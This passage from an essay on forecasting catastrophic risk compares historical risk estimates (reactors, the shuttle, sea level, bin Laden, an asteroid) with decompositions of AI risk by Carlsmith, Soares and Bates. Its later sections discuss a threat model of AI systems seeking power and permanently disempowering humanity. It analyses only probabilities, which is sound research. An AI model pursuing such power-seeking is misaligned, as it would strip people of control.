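It's hard to say how this caution would apply to AI. The probabilities in the experiment were about a plan that somebody wanted to carry out, but a p(doom) might make an official more cautious either about letting companies build superintelligence or about an expensive treaty to stop them. The experiment also included no proposals with a small chance of an enormous loss.

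Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether people trust a source less when it admits uncertainty. Their five experiments involved 5,780 people in all, including readers of a BBC News article, and used facts such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Adding a numerical range lowered trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. These results are encouraging for forecasters who give ranges, but people may accept a narrow range from a statistical office more readily than a scientist's estimate that the chance of extinction is between 1% and 50%.

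People also take a precise estimate as a sign that the speaker is confident, and prefer advice from people who give one, as Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez and her colleagues found in 2014. The illusion of rigor seems most likely to arise from such precision. The forecasters of the Good Judgment Project mostly avoided it without being told to, giving multiples of five in nearly three-quarters of their forecasts. If Anna tells a minister that the risk is 13.2%, he may think she has a method for finding the last digit. She would do better to say "somewhere around 10 or 15%, and most of that comes from my doubts about my own model".

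## Case histories from reactors, spaceflight, climate, intelligence and asteroids

Public bodies have often had to decide, as Anna does, whether to put a number on a danger they only partly understood. Their cases are useful evidence because people could later compare the numbers with what happened, which nobody could do if AI caused human extinction.

### The reactor study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how likely a serious reactor accident was, partly to help Congress decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. The operating record was too short to settle the question. By 1975, commercial reactors of the relevant kind had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, but there would have been a better than one-in-three chance of that even if the probability of a meltdown had been as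 high as 1 in 200 per reactor per year.

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a team of about 60 people calculated the risk of a reactor accident from the probabilities of the failures that could lead to it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and traces it back to pumps, valves and operators' mistakes, for which the team had some data. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch of the event tree gives the chance of that accident.

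Multiplying failure rates understates the risk when failures have a common cause. Two pumps that each fail one time in 100 will fail together one time in 10,000 if they are independent. If a tenth of the first pump's failures come from a fire or flood that also disables the second, both will fail about one time in 1,000.

The model was only partly settled. Engineers understood the physics of a melting core fairly well, but nobody had mapped the ways a core could melt in such detail before. Rasmussen's team still put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and thought their probabilities for nuclear accidents could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. In the executive summary, they put the chance of an accident at one of 100 reactors killing 1,000 people at one in a million per year, the same as for a meteor striking an American population center.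 They conceded that they couldn't prove their list of accidents was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one.

After complaints from Congress about the summary, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, successor to the Atomic Energy Commission, asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, couldn't tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, because they had found faults in both directions. Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising, as the crew at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did during a fire in 1975, which made the estimate too high. The team had also dealt poorly with common causes of failure, which probably made it too low. The reviewers were certain only that the error bands were too narrow, and they couldn't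 say by how much. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty but that he couldn't accuse it of understating the danger.

Lewis and his colleagues nevertheless recommended that the commission use the method more. They thought the study had made reactor safety a more rational subject, above all by laying out how accidents unfold. Where data were missing, they advised engineers to keep mapping accident sequences and state the limits of their knowledge, "without pressure to quantify" what could not be quantified, except to set bounds on it. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give much confidence that a meltdown was far less likely than experience alone could show.

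The commission accepted these findings in a statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress that January. It withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. Its staff could still use the study's probabilities to compare two designs, provided that they took account of Lewis's criticisms, but not as the main basis for any decision. Trusting the comparisons more than the overall figure makes sense if most of the estimates share the same error. If every estimate is ten times too low, the overall figure is also ten times too low, but the most dangerous sequence still ranks first. The ranking can be wrong only if some estimates are further off than others, as might be true of those for fires and earthquakes, which Lewis's group thought the study had dismissed too quickly.

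Ten weeks after the statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Rasmussen's team had found that much of the risk came from small leaks of coolant, operators' errors, and "transients", which are upsets that require the reactor to shut down. Lewis's group had complained in 1978 that the commission's research and regulation didn't reflect this. At Three Mile Island, a transient led to a small leak through a valve that had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's list of accident sequences could have drawn attention to that combination, but a better estimate of the overall risk wouldn't have.

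The list was also incomplete. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, point out that the accident became a meltdown mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, which the study hadn't considered. They count three core-melt accidents worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000, which is four times the study's estimate. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, at ten times the estimated rate. They attribute only the third, at Fukushima, to a kind of risk that analysts already knew about. Counting that accident alone gives a rate of 1 in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's estimate.

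So the part of the risk that Rasmussen's team modelled may have been about right, and most of the error came from what they left out. Three accidents are too few to be sure, and one of them, Chernobyl, involved a type of reactor that the study didn't cover. The comparison also changes if one counts melted cores instead of accidents, because three reactors melted at Fukushima. The total is then five, which is nearly seven times the estimate and outside the study's stated error band.

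The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept using the method. In 1989 it had a special committee of outside experts review its successor to WASH-1400, because a weak review had been one of the main complaints about the original.

### The shuttle's missing statistics

NASA had avoided such calculations since the 1960s. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Haggai Cohen, a former deputy chief engineer, explaining why. He said General Electric had put the chance of landing a man on the moon and bringing him back safely at less than 5%, and that NASA's administrator disbanded the effort because he thought the figure would do irreparable harm if it became public.

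The figure was almost certainly wrong. Six of the seven Apollo missions sent to land on the moon did so and returned, and the seventh crew survived. If each mission had really had a 5% chance of success, the probability of six or more successes in seven attempts would have been about one in ten million. Someone who favours withholding numbers could fairly cite this case, since a shaky calculation might have ended a programme that worked. But NASA abandoned the method along with the number. Its managers relied on engineering judgment instead, so they didn't collect the statistics that a better calculation would have needed. They could later give that lack of data as a reason for not calculating the risk.

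They had to produce numbers anyway once they planned to launch the space probe Galileo, which carried plutonium, from a shuttle. Federal rules required an estimate of the chance of an accident that would scatter it. IEEE Spectrum describes a series of studies:

| Study | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1979–82 | Loss of the shuttle during launch | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
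| Teledyne Energy Systems, 1983 | Failure of a solid-fuel booster | About 1 in 100 |
| Johnson Space Center, 1985 | Fracture in a booster's case or joints | 1 in 100,000 |
| Planning Research Corp., 1988 | Loss of the shuttle before it releases its payload | 1 in 78 |

The Wiggins analysts found that earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically in between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34 launches. The committee overseeing their contract decided that the shuttle's boosters were better, and told them to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. The Teledyne analysts said this had "no quantitative justification at all". At the Johnson Space Center, NASA's own staff gave a booster fracture a grade of 2 on a likelihood scale. In a separate table, that grade corresponded to the word "remote" and the number 1 in 100,000. The number therefore expressed a verbal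 judgment, though a reader who saw only the number would reasonably suppose that someone had calculated it.

On 28 January 1986, on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, hot gas burned through a joint in one of Challenger's boosters, and the shuttle broke up with seven people aboard. Five weeks later NASA's chief engineer told Congress that a risk of 1 in 1,000 was probably a little pessimistic. He put the real risk at 1 in 100,000 but also called that figure "our design objective", so he was presenting a target as a forecast.

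The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' odds, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Estimates of the chance of a main engine failure varied just as widely. An independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at NASA's Marshall center at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000.

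Feynman made his own estimates from the record. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed (about 1 in 25). Allowing for early design errors, he guessed 1 in 50 for mature rockets, or perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care, and then doubled the risk because each shuttle had two. For the engines, he noted 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He thought at least one more surprise was likely in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission takes about 500 seconds, so he put the chance of failure at 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The estimates are crude, but a reader can see where each part comes from and dispute it.

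Feynman was harder on a more sophisticated model, which predicted erosion in the rubber rings that sealed the booster's joints. Hot gas had eroded some of the rings on earlier flights. Engineers fitted a curve to the erosion data and used it to argue that the damage would stay within limits, but some measurements were twice or half what the curve predicted. Officials also claimed a safety factor of three, because the gas had eaten only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test. Feynman answered that the designers hadn't meant the rings to erode at all, so the partial erosion didn't show a safety factor, just as a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge wouldn't show one.

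The demand for numbers also did harm. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the cold might stiffen the rings. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, told the commission that people on the call had asked him to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't because he didn't have the data, though he knew the cold was a change for the worse. The managers went ahead with the launch. His argument was better than the 1 in 100,000 estimate, but it lost partly because he couldn't put it in figures. An institution that lets people withhold numbers has to be willing to act on concerns that come without them.

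Feynman did, however, find the gap between the engineers and the managers by comparing their numbers. If both groups had only called the shuttle reliable, nobody would have known that they disagreed about the risk of failure by a factor of a thousand.

After 30 years of shuttle flights, Hamlin's *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011) used NASA's final risk model to estimate the danger at each stage. She found little improvement over the first 25 flights, because NASA hadn't dealt with the main causes of the risk, and large improvements only after the accidents made those causes plain. Benjamin and colleagues report her estimate of the risk of losing the crew on the first flight as 1 in 12. If that is right, NASA had only about a 12% chance of getting through the first 24 flights without losing a crew. It did get through them, and this may have encouraged the managers, since good luck looked the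 same as safety from the outside.

Benjamin and colleagues then removed from the model what NASA had learned from its two fatal accidents. They estimated that a detailed calculation just before Challenger's last flight would have put the risk at about a fifth of its true level, which is still far higher than 1 in 100,000. A similar calculation before the 87th flight would have put it at a third of the true level. An assessment in 1998 put the risk at 1 in 234. Five years later, foam from the fuel tank damaged Columbia's wing and killed another seven people. In all, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

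By then NASA was using its model much as Lewis had recommended for reactors. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues write in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that the model was meant to identify what contributed to the risk and by how much, so that managers could decide what to fix. NASA kept revising the model.

### When climate scientists may attach a likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has written rules for the choice that NASA left to its managers. A 2010 guidance note by Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues sets out the current version. The panel's report writers first judge the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. They then use that judgment to assign a finding a confidence level, from "very low" to "very high". This level describes how well supported the finding is, and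 the writers may not treat it as a probability.

Authors may also attach a likelihood, such as "exceptionally unlikely" for at most 1%, if they can justify it. Under the note, how precise a finding can be depends on how much is known. When scientists know too little about the processes behind a result, authors should only describe the evidence and agreement. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they can state the direction and their confidence in it. With more knowledge they can give an order of magnitude, then a range, then a likelihood for that range, and finally a full probability distribution. A likelihood can come from statistics, models or formally collected expert opinion, so the rules allow numbers based on judgment. But an author who gives a likelihood without mentioning confidence implies that confidence is high or very high.

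The note also suggests that each author write down a judgment before the group talks, so that the group doesn't converge too early or stay too close to the figures in the last report. Hemming and her colleagues also had their reef forecasters make individual judgments before group discussion.

Someone assessing extinction risk from AI under these rules would probably have to stop near the bottom of the ladder or give a likelihood labeled "low confidence". The panel's experience with sea level shows how stopping near the bottom can affect readers.

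In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise between 18 and 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending mainly on emissions. It noted in the table's heading that these figures excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica had recently sped up in ways that the ice-sheet models of the time couldn't reproduce. The IPCC calculated that the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if the extra flow grew in step with temperature. It said scientists understood too little to assess the likelihood of larger values, or to give a best estimate or an upper bound for sea-level rise.

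They followed the advice to wait for a settled model for one part of the sum, and published the total without that part. The panel's 2001 report had given an upper end of 88 centimetres. Some commentators compared this with the new upper end of 59 centimetres and announced that the panel had cut its forecast by a third, although the two reports differed in what they covered and how they expressed uncertainty. In *Science* in 2007, Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued that the panel's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to the numbers everyone could agree on, which then anchored policymakers, and away from less likely outcomes that might matter more. A careful reader of the table would have seen the exclusion, but anyone who remembered only "59 centimetres" was in effect assuming that the missing ice would add nothing.

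People who had to build sea walls needed the gap filled, so in 2008 a Dutch government committee asked scientists to do it. The committee planned for a sea-level rise of 65 to 130 centimetres on the Dutch coast by 2100, as an upper range for safety.

Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall then estimated the missing part by asking glaciologists, and published the results in 2013. They used the statistician Roger Cooke's method, in which experts first give ranges for quantities that the researchers can check. The researchers then combine the experts' answers about the future, giving more weight to experts who did well on the first questions. The combined estimate was that the ice sheets would add 29 centimetres to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84. In 2019 Bamber, Aspinall, Cooke and two others reported a larger exercise with 22 experts. For a world about 5°C warmer, the median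 estimate of the ice sheets' contribution was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178. Adding the other causes of sea-level rise gave a 5% chance of more than two metres in total.

The experts were less certain in the second exercise than in the first, despite several more years of research. They had learned about new ways for Antarctic ice to collapse, so their greater uncertainty doesn't mean the method failed. Because research can widen a range, forecasters who wait for the model to settle may find it less settled later.

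Nobody can yet score these estimates for 2100. The checkable questions showed which glaciologists gave sensible ranges for ice measurements, but perhaps not which of them would be right about a collapse that no one has observed. In its 2021 report, the IPCC kept a "likely" range based on processes that scientists understood fairly well. For the poorly understood processes, it added a separate statement that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 couldn't be ruled out under very high emissions. It labelled that statement low confidence, so readers see the warning alongside the number.

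### The compound in Abbottabad

In early 2011 American intelligence officers suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had traced one of his former couriers to the house. The people there burned their rubbish and had no telephone or internet connection. A tall man sometimes walked in the garden, but nobody had managed to photograph his face. All of this was consistent with bin Laden living there, but the resident might have been someone else who wanted privacy.

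No official document giving the officers' probabilities is public. We know them mostly from interviews the participants gave later, many of them to the journalist Mark Bowden for *The Finish* (2012). By his account, the leader of the team tracking bin Laden was 95% sure, many others said about 80%, and some went as low as 40% or 30%. Michael Morell, the deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, said 60%. He told President Obama that the circumstantial case for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq had been stronger, and the agencies had been wrong about that.

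Everyone had nearly the same evidence but reached different estimates, so the model was plainly unsettled if the test is whether different people agree. According to Morell, those who had spent recent years successfully tracking terrorists were confident, while those who had lived through the Iraq failure weren't. The range of estimates therefore reflected the analysts' past experience as well as what they knew about the house.

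Obama told Bowden that he had found these figures unhelpful because they disguised uncertainty. He said at the time that the odds were about even and that he would decide on that basis. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 2015 that he and his advisers had confused the chance that bin Laden was there with their confidence in the estimate of that chance. Someone who is unsure whether the chance is 40% or 80% shouldn't say 50% just to express uncertainty. A plain average of 95%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 30% is 61%, and an adviser who thinks some of those analysts are more reliable should move the average towards their estimates.

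The disagreement may have mattered less than it seemed. Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, had arranged a final review of the evidence by analysts new to the case. Their lowest estimate was about 40%, and he reportedly told Obama that this was still far better than anything the agencies had had for ten years. If the raid was worth its risks at 40%, nobody needed to settle whether the probability was 60% or 95%. Waiting was also risky, because the secret could leak and a raid needed a moonless night. Obama sent the commandos, who found and killed bin Laden on 2 May 2011.

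Bin Laden was in the compound, so the 95% forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.0025 and the 30% forecast gets 0.49. One outcome is too little to show who had judged the evidence better. If the target turns out to be in the house in six out of ten such cases, Morell's 60% was the best forecast.

The American standard for intelligence reports, Intelligence Community Directive 203, has included a table of probability terms since a revision in January 2015:

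| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also requires analysts to explain the basis for their uncertainty, and bars them from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. That addresses the confusion Friedman and Zeckhauser described. It wouldn't have made the analysts agree, because their estimates for Abbottabad ranged from "unlikely" to the edge of "almost certain". The table starts at 1%, so it has no term for an adviser's 0.5% estimate of AI extinction risk.

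### An asteroid's changing odds

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and it had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA published its estimate and updated it as new observations arrived:

| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact in 2032 |
|---|---|
| 27 January | Just over 1% |
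| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

NASA's estimate of the asteroid's impact probability tripled in three weeks and then fell by a factor of nearly 800 in six days. The model behind it, gravity plus a few small corrections, hadn't changed. Someone who judged forecasts by their stability would have thought this one hopeless. The European Space Agency's own calculation from the same observations peaked at 2.8%.

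The odds rose and fell as new observations narrowed the asteroid's possible paths. Astronomers know an asteroid's position only roughly, so they calculate a spread of paths that fit the observations and see what share of them hit the Earth. Suppose the possible paths in 2032 are evenly spread along a line 1.27 million kilometres long that crosses the Earth. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it covers 1% of the line. If better observations cut the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the Earth covers just over 3%. As further observations shorten the line, the chance of impact keeps climbing while the Earth is still on it and drops to almost nothing once the Earth is off it.

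A rise to 3% on the way to zero is therefore normal, as astronomers said at the time. They could not have justified reporting a lower number in January to avoid alarm, even though the odds would probably fall. At 3.1%, the figure had about a 97% chance of dropping to zero and a 3% chance of rising to 100%, which still averages to 3.1%. By the same test, if Anna expects her estimate to be lower next year on average, she should lower it now.

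The number also led to specific actions. International groups had agreed in advance that a 1% chance of impact would trigger a formal warning for objects above a certain size and, for larger ones, lead space agencies to start considering a deflection mission. Astronomers got time on large telescopes, including the James Webb Space Telescope, to refine their estimate of the orbit. Some newspapers were more dramatic than NASA, but within a month the public had seen the estimated risk appear, grow and disappear, and could understand why.

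### When the numbers helped

In these cases, the quality of the numbers did not always depend on whether the model was settled. Rasmussen's model was unsettled, but its overall figure came within a factor of ten of the record. NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 was wrong because there was hardly any model behind it. A rule against numbers from unsettled models would have blocked both, along with Feynman's rough figures, which were the best of the three.

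A better test is whether readers can check how a number was reached. Feynman gave the count of rockets behind his 1 in 50 and the allowance he had made for early design errors. The lookup table at the Johnson Space Center offered nothing to check, and the reactor study's executive summary left out most of what readers would have needed to question it. By this standard, a guess can be acceptable if its author says it is a guess.

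It also matters who gives the number. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that NASA had assured Americans that the shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747. NASA needed Congress to keep paying for the programme, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which started the reactor study, had spent years promoting nuclear power. Both produced reassuring figures. Forecasters with such interests don't always reassure, since General Electric gave a gloomy figure for Apollo even though it was a contractor with good reason to want the programme to continue. But a listener should still ask what a forecaster would lose by giving a different answer, whether the forecaster works on safety at an AI company or campaigns to stop that company.

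Some readers of the IPCC's sea-level range kept the number and dropped the caveat, even though the IPCC had said exactly what it left out and had nothing obvious to gain from the omission. When part of a risk is too poorly understood to be given a likelihood, a rough bound with a warning is probably safer than a precise total for the rest. A forecaster who estimates the risk of AI takeover but not of AI-assisted war should expect people to repeat the figure as if it covered both.

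These cases don't test whether early numbers help, because they are few and people remember them for their endings. Nobody has collected the rough estimates that helped an engineer choose the right valve, or the vague warnings that kept a rocket on the ground. Hindsight also distorts how people judge the forecasts. Rasmussen's team listed thousands of accident paths, and a meltdown by almost any of the prominent ones would have made the list look prophetic. If the tall man in the garden had not been bin Laden, the 95% estimate would now be a standard example of the danger of putting numbers on a hunch.

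## Estimates calculated from models of AI risk

People who calculate p(doom) have to rely on judgment because there are no past cases of superhuman AI to count, whereas Feynman could start his estimate of the shuttle's risk from a count of failed rockets. They usually use decomposition, which means splitting the catastrophe into steps, estimating the probability of each one and combining the results.

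Carlsmith made the best-known calculation while he was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky helped to found. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems escape human control and take power by 2070. He chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

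### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain by having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true. The last two columns show what happens to the total if one probability moves by ten percentage points and the rest stay put:

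| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Total if 10 points lower | Total if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
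| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. This includes outcomes in which people lose all power but survive, so it isn't a probability of extinction. It leaves out catastrophes in which people use obedient AI systems to do the damage. Dividing by 0.65, the probability of the first premise, gives a risk of about 8% if APS systems become feasible by 2070.

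Carlsmith explained each figure. For example, he gave the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, which is far short of humans losing control. But he also thought that a world that had allowed that much damage would be in serious trouble.

Changing any one of Carlsmith's six probabilities by ten percentage points has little effect on the overall estimate. The effect is larger when they all move together, as they would if he were generally more pessimistic or optimistic. Lowering all six by ten points gives 1.6%, and raising them all (with the last one capped at 100%) gives 12.7%. When he tested low and high values for every premise, his results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also said in a footnote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

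### The revision

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He wrote that his probability estimates had shifted, but he left the printed probabilities unchanged and gave no new figures for the six premises. The premises themselves also stayed the same, so the increase appears to come from new inputs to the same model.

The meaning of a higher estimate depends on which inputs changed. Raising each of the first five premises by ten points gives 12%, which would suggest he had become more worried about everything. Raising only the two 40% premises to 56% gives 10%, which would mean he now expected alignment to be harder and a rescue less likely. A funder might respond to the second change by paying for more alignment research, but wouldn't learn much from the first. Readers can dispute the individual premises behind the 5%, but they can't do that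 with the 10%.

When Carlsmith revised his estimate, his list of steps had not changed after a year of criticism, so in one sense his model was settled. Yet his estimate at least doubled from 5%, though a rise to just over 10% would be hardly bigger than the swings he had already reported from one mood to another. A forecaster who had waited for the list to stop changing would still have published an unstable number.

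### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks this kind of calculation is biased towards low answers, and he calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that a person can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

A well-known example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying those chances gives about 1.6%. But the stages weren't independent, because a candidate who survived the early ones was probably stronger than Silver had thought, and so had a better than even chance in the later ones.

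People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier stages have already happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and that there are three safeguards. Each fails 10% of the time in a careful world and 90% of the time in a careless one. A forecaster who considers each safeguard separately should give it a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying these gives a 12.5% chance that all three fail. But the first failure is strong evidence that the world is careless. After it, the second safeguard has an 82% chance of failing, and if that fails too, the third has an 89% chance. The correct answer is 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%, nearly three times as high.

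Reluctance to give very high probabilities has a similar effect. Someone who never goes above 90% will give ten certain steps a combined probability of at most 35%. A chain of premises also leaves out every route to the same outcome that doesn't require all of them. For instance, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in Carlsmith's second premise.

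Carlsmith discussed all these problems in his report. He agreed that his total was a lower bound because it left out some routes, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for them, though he had no principled way to choose the amount. To check whether the number of premises had lowered his answer, he rewrote the argument with three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. As he said himself, this is weak evidence, because he was already used to the longer version and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

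His better reply was that the alternatives have faults too. Some events do need many steps, and someone who guesses the total directly, or uses very few premises, may forget how many. titotal makes the same point about Silver, whose method would have worked well for earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain, who led the polls for a while and then faded.

Yudkowsky's objection therefore gives a forecaster good reasons to recheck the later probabilities in a chain, but no way to work out how far to raise them. If it justified an increase of any size, people could use it to reject every low estimate whose calculation was shown.

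### Soares's figures

Nate Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2021 and gave a much higher estimate. He put the chance that somebody would build AGI by 2070 at 85%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at 77% or more. He too thought that splitting disaster into a long chain of conditions pushes the estimate down.

His later essay, *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)*, instead lists what has to go right. The world has to be in a state where AI can be used well, somebody has to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organization that builds the system has to be run well enough to deploy it safely. If each of these has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of a good outcome is 12.5%.

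Critics can reply that Soares's list has the same bias in the opposite direction. A forecaster who hesitates to give high probabilities will underestimate the chance of survival, and she may overlook ways humanity could survive without meeting every condition. Carlsmith had also written a positive version of his argument, in which humanity avoids disaster if any one of his six premises is false. He and Soares disagree about whether survival requires only one of several conditions or all of them.

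Anna could check her two lists against each other in an hour, without any new evidence about AI, provided that they describe the same event and period. If her conditions for disaster give 5% and her conditions for safety give 12.5%, she has left 82.5% of the probability unaccounted for, and at least one list is badly wrong.

The calculation also shows that Soares and Carlsmith disagree mostly about what happens after the technology arrives. Carlsmith's figures imply a risk of about 8% from that point, while Soares's imply about 90%. Their disagreement about timelines matters much less. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's 85% for his first premise, which covers timelines, his total would rise only from 5.1% to 6.7%.

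### Bates's distributions

Carlsmith multiplied six single-number estimates. In 2022 Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that this was the wrong way to handle inputs that nobody knows well. Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 15% if somebody builds AGI.

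Bates asked 42 readers of blogs and forums that discuss AI risk to assign probabilities to a version of Carlsmith's premises. The survey assumed that AGI would arrive and dropped the 2070 deadline. It also added a question about whether people would deliberately give an AI system catastrophic tasks, to exclude those cases. Multiplying the average answers to each question gave 18.7%. Respondents' direct guesses at the overall probability averaged 23.2%.

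Next Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no aliens. A computer picks one person's answer to the first question at random, another person's answer to the second, and so on, then multiplies the six answers. Repeating this 5,000 times gives a spread of possible results instead of a single number.

When the drawn probabilities were multiplied, a little over half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. A high draw can't offset a low one in this calculation. For example, four draws of 60% and one of 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth draw of 100% leaves that unchanged. The typical result is therefore well below the average, which a few very high results pull up.

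The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. Calculating it means converting each of the 5,000 probabilities into odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back into a probability. The figure is close to a typical value among the 5,000 probabilities. Their ordinary average is about 9.7%, six times as high.

### Which average?

The two averages can lead to opposite decisions. Anna considers her two models of AI risk equally likely, and they give risks of 0.1% and 5%. The ordinary, or arithmetic, mean is 2.55%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.72%. The safety measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 1%, so she should adopt it if she uses the arithmetic mean but not if she uses the geometric mean.

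The arithmetic mean is correct here. If 2,000 planets were in Anna's position, half of them with each level of risk, about one of the safer planets and 50 of the more dangerous ones would suffer the catastrophe. That is 51 in 2,000, or 2.55%, so an estimate of 0.72% would be far too low.

Several readers made this objection to Bates, and the essay's own results support it. If there is a 5% chance that we live in a world where the risk is at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, so the total can't be 1.6%.

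When several forecasters give separate opinions about one event, some theoretical and practical evidence favors taking the geometric mean of their odds, because it takes proper account of someone who says one in a thousand when others say one in ten. The dispute therefore depends on what the 5,000 numbers represent. The geometric mean may be a sensible way to pool them if they are opinions, but Bates mostly described them as worlds we might be living in, and in that case the arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability.

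Bates replied that any single average is misleading and that the spread matters instead. The spread does matter when somebody can discover which case is real, as with Anna's two models, but the survey can't show whether anybody can. A respondent who thinks our survival depends on a pure coin toss in 2040 would answer 50%. So would one who thinks it equally likely that alignment is almost certainly easy or almost certainly hopeless, but only this second respondent could learn more by finding out which is true.

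The random mixing causes a further problem, because optimists tend to be optimistic about more than one question. Imagine a survey of two people, one who answers 10% to all six questions and one who answers 99%. Their own totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer mixes their answers, the average falls to 2.6%. Bates acknowledged this weakness and, when readers asked, recalculated the results in other ways:

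| What was done with the survey answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Average people's direct guesses at the total | 23.2% |
| Average each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Mix answers at random, arithmetic mean | 9.7% |
| Mix at random without the most extreme answers, geometric mean of odds | About 7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
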